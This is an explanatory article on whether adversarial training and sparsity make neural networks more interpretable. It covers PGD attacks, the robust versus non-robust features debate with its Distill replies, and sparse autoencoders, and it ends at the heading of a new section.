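# Adversarial training and sparsity as ways to make neural networks more interpretable

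## What adversarial training, sparsity and interpretability mean

A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers usually train networks for accuracy alone, and the result often works well without anyone being able to explain how. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned and how it arrives at its answers. Most of them study networks that have already been trained, but some change the training itself in the hope of producing a network that is easier to understand.

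Adversarial training and sparsity are two such changes. Adversarial training trains a network on inputs that have been altered slightly to make it fail. A sparse network has few connections, or few neurons active at a time. Sparsity could plausibly make a network easier to interpret, since there is less to examine. The link between adversarial training and interpretability was a surprise because, as Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, the training objective does not include interpretability.

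### A small image classifier

A simple example is a network that sorts images of handwritten digits. Its input is a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values. The first layer has 32 neurons. Each neuron multiplies every brightness value by its own weight for that pixel, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This cutoff at zero is called ReLU, and the output is the neuron's activation on that image. A last layer of ten neurons, one per digit, combines the 32 activations in the same way but without the cutoff, giving each digit a score. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score. This network has 784 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 25,408 weights.

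Larger networks stack more layers, each working on the outputs of earlier ones, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), explains. Most image networks are convolutional, meaning that a neuron applies one small set of weights, a filter, at every position in the image. Training works the same way in all these networks. A loss function turns the network's scores and the correct label into one number, which is high when the network gives the right answer little probability. The training program computes how the loss would change with each weight, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

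A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical stroke or a dog's ear. Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, and sometimes the feature is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

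The digit images come from MNIST, a dataset from 1994 that researchers still use for quick experiments. It holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, one per digit. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed in *Cold Case* how MNIST's makers produced it. The makers took digits written by Census Bureau employees and high school students, scaled each one to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, and placed it in a 28-by-28 frame with its center of gravity in the middle. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, though most experiments rescale them to between 0 and 1. The task is easy by current standards, and even LeNet-5, an old convolutional design, misclassifies only about 0.8% of the test images.

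Many of the best-known pictures of "interpretable" networks come from ImageNet, a far larger collection of labeled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that made it a standard test from 2010 on. The contest's first version had roughly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which used them at 256 by 256 pixels in its experiments. A color image of that size contains 196,608 numbers, about 250 times as many as an MNIST image. The images in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, are between the two in size.

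### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that random noise must be very strong to fool most networks, whereas a tiny change in the right direction works on virtually any image. This is because random changes to hundreds of pixels largely cancel out in a neuron's weighted sum of its inputs, but an attacker who knows the weights can choose every change to push the sum in the same direction.

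An adversarial attack adds a change *δ* to an image *x*. The perturbation budget *ε* (epsilon) is the largest size of *δ* allowed, and it means little unless the norm used to measure that size is given. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of *δ*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows every pixel to change by 0.3 at once, which gives *δ* an L2 length of 8.4.

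Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made 0.3 the usual L∞ budget for MNIST in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. This is a generous budget, since they remark that an attacker with anything above 0.5 could turn every image a uniform gray. For the photographs of CIFAR-10, they used 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.03. Their ordinary MNIST network classified 99.2% of the clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack within the 0.3 budget.

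Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that make the average loss *L* small on images *x* with labels *y*. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any permitted change to a given image can produce with the current weights. The expectation averages this loss over the data, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make the average lowest. With a budget of zero, the formula becomes ordinary training.

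Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so training relies on an approximation. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an L∞ budget runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient, which is how much the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step *α*, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
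4. Project the result back into the budget: any pixel now more than *ε* from its original value goes back to the limit. Pixels also have to stay between black and white.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

For an L2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens *δ* whenever it is longer than *ε*. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 rounds with steps of 0.01. The training program then updates the weights as usual, using the altered image and its original label. Since the weights have changed, the next batch needs fresh attacks. The 40 rounds add 40 gradient computations to each update, which is the main reason the method is slow.

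The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size *ε*, so it needs less computation than projected gradient descent (PGD), but it is a poor substitute in training. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with it kept 95.1% accuracy against the one-step attack and 0.0% against PGD. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change to an image, and the evidence for trusting it is empirical. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the losses it reached were all similar. Reported robust accuracy still depends on the strength of the attack. Their adversarially trained MNIST network scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

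A robust network keeps most of its accuracy when inputs change within the budget. The MNIST network meets this definition, and its accuracy on clean images is 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Researchers also call networks like this one robust, although it loses about half its accuracy under attack.

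### Three kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most of a network's connection weights are exactly zero. Once training ends, the same weights are zero for every input. Researchers can make a network sparse by pruning it, which means removing weights or neurons after training and often retraining what is left, or they can enforce sparsity throughout training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, enforced it throughout training in small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. After every update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and in their sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

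Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input. A completely different set of neurons can be active on the next input, and every weight may still be nonzero. Gao and colleagues also imposed mild activation sparsity, with about 1 in 4 activations nonzero.

In a third sense, sparsity describes the explanation of a single prediction. An attribution method estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's output on one image, and the explanation is sparse when a few pixels account for nearly all of the total. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to the input. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a refinement called integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual one.

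Each kind can occur alone, as an example with five neurons shows. Suppose an image has five pixels with values from 0 to 1. Each of five ReLU neurons can connect to every pixel, so there are 25 possible weights. The network's score is the sum of the five activations.

In network A, each of the five neurons connects to its own pixel with weight 1, and twenty weights are zero. But when every pixel in an image is lit, all five neurons are active, and the score depends equally on all five pixels.

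In network B, each neuron has weight +1 from its own pixel and −1 from each of the other four. It becomes active only if its pixel is brighter than the other four combined, so at most one neuron is active for any image. Activations are therefore as sparse as they can be, even though none of the weights is zero. When a neuron is active, a small change in any of the five pixels moves the score by the same amount, so the gradient is not sparse at all.

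Network C has weight 1 from the first pixel to every neuron. Each of the other four pixels has weight 1 to four neurons and weight −4 to the fifth. A bias of 20 keeps all five neurons active for any image. Summing the neurons cancels the contributions of those four pixels, so the score is five times the first pixel plus a constant. The explanation includes only the first pixel, although every weight and neuron is in use.

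| Network | Nonzero weights | Active neurons | Pixels with nonzero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 25 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 25 of 25 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| C | 25 of 25 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In real networks, different kinds of sparsity can occur together. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights also made some of the activations sparser. But Chalasani and colleagues found a case where sparse weights and sparse explanations seem not to go together. They measured the sparsity of explanations with the Gini index, which is near 0 when all pixels matter equally and near 1 when a few dominate. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06, while a penalty on the size of the weights raised it by 0.004. They concluded that in deep networks sparse explanations do not necessarily come from sparse weights. The evidence is indirect, since such a penalty shrinks weights without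 guaranteeing that many reach zero.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders use sparsity too, but only after training is over. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer of a finished network as a sum of a few learned directions. Bricken and colleagues applied one to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. For an activation vector *x* (here a list of 512 activations, not an image) the autoencoder computes

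$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where each *d*ᵢ is a direction, *b* is a constant vector and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of direction *i* on this input. A layer of weights followed by a ReLU produces the strengths, so none is negative and many can be exactly zero. The autoencoder's own loss has two parts: the squared error of the reconstruction, and a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with few directions, while the total number of directions can be much larger than the number of neurons. In their main analysis it was 4,096. They fitted it to 8 billion activation vectors, and many of the resulting directions had a clearer meaning than the neurons did.

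All of this leaves the original network's weights, polysemantic neurons and outputs unchanged. A readable set of directions is therefore a better description of the network, but it is not evidence that the network has become simpler. The description is also approximate, and it doesn't explain whatever the reconstruction misses.

### Four meanings of "more interpretable"

In research on adversarial training, "more interpretable" often means that pictures made from a network make more sense to people. One such picture is a feature visualization, which a program makes by adjusting an input until it strongly activates a chosen neuron or direction. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) started from photographs or random noise and followed the gradient to maximize the activation of one neuron near the end of the network. The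 resulting images mostly looked meaningless to people when the network was ordinary, but showed recognizable objects and textures when it had been adversarially trained against perturbations of limited L2 size, even without the smoothing techniques that feature visualizations usually need.

Judging these pictures by eye is prone to wishful thinking, so *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could use them to predict a neuron's activation. Online workers saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were feature visualizations in one version of the test and real photographs in the other.

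Other work looks at input gradients. Drawn as an image, the gradient of an ordinary network tends to look like static, while a clean one concentrates on the object. Lunk and colleagues measured this using the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the share of pixels below a fixed threshold, and the Hoyer sparsity, which compares the L1 norm with the L2 norm and runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single nonzero pixel. The choice of measure matters because halving every gradient value halves the L1 norm and puts more pixels below the threshold, but leaves the pattern and the Hoyer sparsity unchanged. In their experiments, L∞ training made gradients sparser on the Hoyer measure, but L2 training did not.

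Researchers who study a network's inner parts often want neurons that each have one meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues' test with real photographs is relevant because a neuron with unrelated triggers should be harder to predict from examples. Bricken and colleagues set a stricter standard for the directions they found. A description has to fit the inputs that activate the direction, across varied data, and match the direction's effect on later layers.

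In the remaining sense, a network is interpretable if its circuits are small. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behavior, described as nodes and connections. Gao and colleagues found circuits by removing as many nodes as they could while the rest still performed a simple task to a set standard. They replaced each removed node's activation with its average value, then counted the remaining connections and averaged the counts over 20 tasks. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and a researcher spent about a day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether a person can explain a single connection, meaning one nonzero weight.

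A network can become more interpretable in one of these senses but not in another. Zimmermann and colleagues included a robust version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, among their nine models. People did significantly better on it than on the ordinary version when they were shown feature visualizations. When they were shown real photographs, the differences among the nine models were mostly not significant, and photographs were far more helpful than visualizations for every model tested with both. Adversarial training most likely improved the visualizations more than it changed how many things each neuron responds to.

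A network can have clean gradients even if its internal computation is hard to follow, as network C shows. Its gradient picks out one pixel, but anyone tracing the computation would have to follow 25 weights and notice that most of their effects cancel. A gradient describes how the output depends on the input near one image, but it doesn't show the steps the network uses to compute that output.

Sparse activation also does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model can predict the next word with certainty when that feature is present, but otherwise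 three words are equally likely, and the average loss is about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, there are always two equally likely words and the loss is about 0.7, so training to reduce loss favors the neuron with two meanings.

A small circuit covers only one task, and a neuron in it may do something else on other inputs. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that matches closing quotation marks to opening ones. When they checked its nodes against the full range of their training data, only some kept a single meaning.

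## The view that adversarial training removes patterns people cannot see

The best-known explanation for the clearer pictures that adversarially trained networks produce comes from Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It holds that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but are invisible to people. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use these patterns along with the visible ones. But a small perturbation can reverse an invisible pattern, so a network that relies on it has a high loss during adversarial training, which pushes the network toward patterns that survive small perturbations. Such perturbations barely affect what people see, so the patterns that remain should be closer to the ones people use.

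On this view, the noisy gradient of an ordinary network accurately shows what the network responds to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that methods for tidying up these gradients therefore hide patterns the network uses. As long as a network relies on patterns people cannot see, the paper argues, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people, so the training itself has to change.

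### One strong feature and many weak ones

Why would a network prefer fragile patterns to solid ones? Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) answered with an artificial dataset in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* + 1 input values. The first value equals the label with probability *p* and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the others is mostly noise, with a slight lean toward the label:

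$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

When *p* = 0.95, *d* = 10,000 and *η* = 0.03, the strong input *x*₁ alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak input gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak inputs has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak inputs.

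Suppose an attacker can change every input by up to 2*η*, or 0.06. This change is tiny compared with the noise in each weak input, and it cannot change the sign of *x*₁. But if the attacker shifts every weak input by 0.06 against the label, their mean moves from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which is what it would be if the label were reversed. The average is then right 0.13% of the time, while a classifier that uses only *x*₁ is still right 95% of the time.

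No classifier can do well on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's error rate on clean examples is at most *e*, then against an L∞ budget of at least 2*η*

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

With *p* = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy can have at most 1.9% robust accuracy. The limit rises to 19% at 99% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. The classifier that uses only *x*₁ achieves this last limit.

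A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean examples shows why. In 5% of clean examples, *x*₁ has the wrong sign and conflicts with the weak inputs. The classifier is wrong on only 1% of all examples, so it is wrong on at most a fifth of these conflicts and follows the weak inputs in at least 80% of them. The attacker can make the 95% of examples where *x*₁ is right look exactly like such conflicts. The classifier still follows the weak inputs at least 80% of the time, but they now point to the wrong label. It is therefore right on at most 20% of that 95%, or 19% of all examples. In the other 5%, the attack makes all the inputs point to the wrong label. More training data would not help, because the limit follows from the distribution itself.

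The results in this setting fit the theory. For a standard type of linear classifier, and weak inputs slightly stronger than in the example (*η* of at least 4/√*d*), Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of *p* on both measures. They saw similar behavior in a linear classifier trained to separate fives from sevens in MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only faintly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight, much as an L1 penalty on the weights would.

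In this dataset, however, accuracy and robustness conflict by design, since no pattern in it is both robust and 99% accurate. Real data may differ. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar distribution on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet ordinary training still finds a fragile one. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training even raised accuracy on unaltered images when the training set was small, especially with MNIST. The artificial dataset shows that fragile patterns can make a network more accurate, but experiments are needed to tell whether photographs contain such patterns.

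### Two altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues began with definitions. A feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, its usefulness is its average agreement with the label, and its robust usefulness is the same average after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

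Here, a non-robust feature is one with clearly positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. In the example above, the weak inputs' average falls in usefulness from 0.95 to −0.95 under attack, while *x*₁ falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter non-robust features out of the CIFAR-10 training images, since nobody can list and delete them all by hand. To replace each image, they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer had nearly the same activations as it had for the original. They gave the new image the original's label. Features that the robust network uses should then still predict the label, while any others come from the unrelated image and should not. As a control, they built a second set of images in the same way using an ordinary network.

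They then trained new networks normally on each set and tested them on the unaltered test images and against attacks of limited L2 size.

| Training | Clean images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, set built from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, set built from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

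A network trained on the filtered images, without attacks, kept 48.2% accuracy at the smaller attack budget, compared with 4.5% for one trained the same way on the original images. Much of the vulnerability therefore depends on what the training images contain. The result held under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. But this network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one, so either the filter let non-robust features through or something else contributes to robustness.

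The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues picked a wrong class for each training image, used PGD to alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network chose that class, and labeled the altered image with it. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabeled, since a photograph that still looks exactly like a cat might be labeled "deer". They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

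When they picked the wrong classes at random, the new network reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs and insects, it reached 87.9%. In a harder version, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". A network that learned the visible patterns from these images would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. The new networks still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, so the perturbations must have contained something that helps to recognize real deer.

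This could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. If both networks learned the same non-robust features from the data, a change to those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabeled set and found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from that set.

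The same paper gives a mathematical reason for cleaner gradients. Suppose two classes form two clouds of points with opposite centers and the same spread. If the inputs are independent, the best ordinary classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. Let the first input have means of ±1 and variance 1, and the second have means of ±0.1 and variance 0.0025. The weights are 1 and 40, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second input, although the classes differ ten times as much in the first. Ilyas and colleagues showed that, in a close approximation, adversarial training with a small L2 budget replaces each variance *σ*² by

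$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where *λ* gets smaller as the budget grows. With *λ* = 10, the variances become 1.19 and 0.117 and the weights 0.84 and 0.85. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two centers drops from 83 to 40 degrees. A picture of this gradient would look more like the difference between the classes, because the classifier now relies less on a precise but fragile input.

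### What robust networks respond to

If adversarial training leaves a network relying on patterns people can see, then altering an image to change the network's prediction should visibly change the image. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by running attacks with budgets far larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, they trained robust networks with an L2 budget of 0.314 and attacked with 4.7. The attacked images looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but often looked like images of another class for robust ones.

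Engstrom and colleagues adjusted one photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer, which the network uses to choose a class, matched those of a second, unrelated photograph. In an ordinary ResNet-50, this took only a slight change, and the result still looked like the first photograph. So images that look nothing alike to a person can have almost identical activations in that layer. In a robust ResNet-50, the result resembled the second photograph. The procedure also worked when it started from random noise, and for kinds of objects that were not in the training data.

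This approximate inversion means that a robust network's activations carry enough information to recover the main visible content of an image. Adversarial training directly requires only that small perturbations not change the answer much, so some stability close to each image is expected. But Engstrom and colleagues could match the second photograph's activations only by allowing changes much larger than those allowed in training, which suggests that the training has a broader effect on what the network learns.

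Their feature visualizations support the same conclusion. Visualizations of robust networks are readable without added constraints, such as random shifts and rotations during the optimization, so the patterns come from the network itself. A given neuron produced the same kind of pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most also showed that pattern. Engstrom and colleagues could also add stripes or red limbs to an animal in a photograph and leave the rest of the scene recognizable. They started the optimization from the photograph and stopped as soon as the chosen neuron was more active than any other in the layer.

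Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this to build a set of image-editing tools in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. To generate an image of a class, they started from a blurry random image with roughly the right colors and followed the gradient toward a higher score for that class. Variations on this procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened small images, and turned horses into zebras and sketches into realistic pictures. On ImageNet, their images beat those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to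 produce confident answers in other classifiers too.

Later image-synthesis research used the same idea. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used the gradients of a robust classifier to steer a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. *MAGIC* (2022) used a classifier trained with a small perturbation budget, which gives usable gradients and reduces accuracy less. The loss of accuracy can be large. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, against 76.1% for the ordinary one, and the network that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate ImageNet pictures was 45% accurate.

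These results are strong evidence that robust networks respond more to patterns people can see, but those patterns can still be the wrong ones. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier on horses and zebras with L∞ perturbations, it relied on the backgrounds, and attempts to turn one animal into the other failed. Clear pictures are also weak evidence that each neuron has a single meaning, as Zimmermann and colleagues' test with real photographs showed.

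### The replies in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with replies from the MIT group. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that two initially skeptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the mislabeled-set experiments. The disagreement was about what the results mean.

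Goh (2019) suspected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of the accuracy came from visible patterns. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with them, but an attack toward "cat" raises the feature by, say, 0.1, and an attack toward "dog" lowers it. This restores a faint correlation that a new network can learn from. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 set with random labels, well above chance. On the set that used the next class in the list, it reached 6.8%, below chance. The 43.7% result on the next-class set is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result on the random-label set.

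In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh found a flaw in the definition. Suppose *r* is a strong, robust input like *x*₁ above, and *n* is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature (*r* + 100*n*)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.64, all of it from *r*. A perturbation of 0.06 to each input barely affects *r* but shifts *n* by six standard deviations, and the feature's robust usefulness falls to about −3.6. The feature therefore meets the definition of useful and non-robust, even though its only predictive part is robust. Goh called such features contaminated. He contrasted them with ensembles, which combine many weak and fragile signals, as in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues.

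The distinction matters for interpretability because, if the non-robust features in photographs were merely contaminated, ordinary networks would be using the same visible patterns as people, with noise mixed in. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conceded in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their definition allows this, but argued that their experiment rules it out. In the set where every cat was labelled "deer", an attack on a contaminated feature would change only the noise. The robust part would still indicate a cat, so a new network would learn to connect it with the label "deer" and would fail on the test images. The networks did not fail, so contamination cannot be the full explanation. Goh agreed that the experiment separates the two cases, but considered it an open problem to find a definition that does.

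Nakkiran (2019) went further in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, and built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He attacked one CIFAR-10 network while requiring ten others, trained from different random starting weights, to keep giving the right answer. This steers the attack away from anything that the networks have in common. He then repeated the mislabeled-set experiment with the next class as the label. The results for an L∞ budget of 8/255 were:

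| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | New network's accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples exploit a quirk of the network they target. They fool that network almost every time, but they don't fool other networks, which also can't learn anything useful from them. Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no fragile patterns. The images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

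Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. Their main point was that if some come from useful features, fixing bugs will not make networks robust. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, since examples without useful features failed to transfer between networks, as their account predicts. This reply is a fair defense of their claim about vulnerability, but it weakens the inference from robustness to interpretability, because part of adversarial training's effect might come from removing quirks unrelated to patterns in the data.

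Networks can learn non-robust features when visible ones compete with them, but they do not always favor the non-robust ones. Engstrom and colleagues reported that networks trained on the set with "deer" labels for cats learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects. Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD found the same for an L2 budget. The new network gave the true class, learned from the perturbations, for 33.2% of test images and the next class in the list, learned from the visible objects, for 27.3%. With the L∞ budget, the network learned more from the visible objects, and the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

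Wallace (2019) raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showing that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even without the perturbations. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labeled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels leak information about the first network. In reply, Engstrom and colleagues agreed that features pass from one network to the next, and gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so mislabels a horse on grass as a frog. People can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels does not by itself show that the features are invisible. In the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the claim that the features are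 invisible rests on the small size of the perturbations.

### What later work made of the theory

The basic experiment has held up well. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated it on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, a network trained on the mislabeled set reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. They chose the wrong labels at random, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh found. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal PathMNIST images from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Accuracy on corrupted images rose for four of the five datasets. Patterns that help on clean test images can therefore reduce accuracy when image quality changes.

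In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much attacks use features and how much they use bugs. They showed each adversarial example to four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If the perturbation also changed these networks' outputs, they counted it as using features, meaning patterns in the data. If it affected only the network it was made for, they called it a bug, though they think most cases lie between the two. Against ordinary networks, many successful attacks with small budgets were bugs, while those with larger budgets mostly used features. Adversarially trained networks resisted both kinds, so adversarial training does more than remove non-robust features. On CIFAR-10, it took a budget of about 32/255 to substantially manipulate these networks' features.

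The same study found that the supposedly robust training set of Ilyas and colleagues still contains non-robust features, so their filter removed only some of them. Against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, adversarial training gave 61.6% robust accuracy, while ordinary training on the robust set gave 2.0%. This test is much harder than the original one because it allows an L2 change of up to 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.5 in the original. The original result still holds for the perturbation sizes it was tested on.

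Other work questions whether robust and non-robust features are separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. It reports that a classifier trained on images in which only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. If the argument is right, adversarial training may change how a network detects a pattern more than which patterns it uses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are of little use when networks learn without labels. This suggests that they are tied to predicting labels and are not general properties of images.

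The patterns may also not be completely invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, accepts that they are real and predictive, and suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. But it also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images, so people can see at least some of what networks respond to when they look for it.

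None of these studies overturns the finding that ordinary networks use fragile patterns that generalize to new images. Researchers still dispute how much of the improvement in robust networks comes from no longer using those patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they store features in overlapping directions, which lets one feature interfere with another.

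## The view that adversarial training separates mixed features

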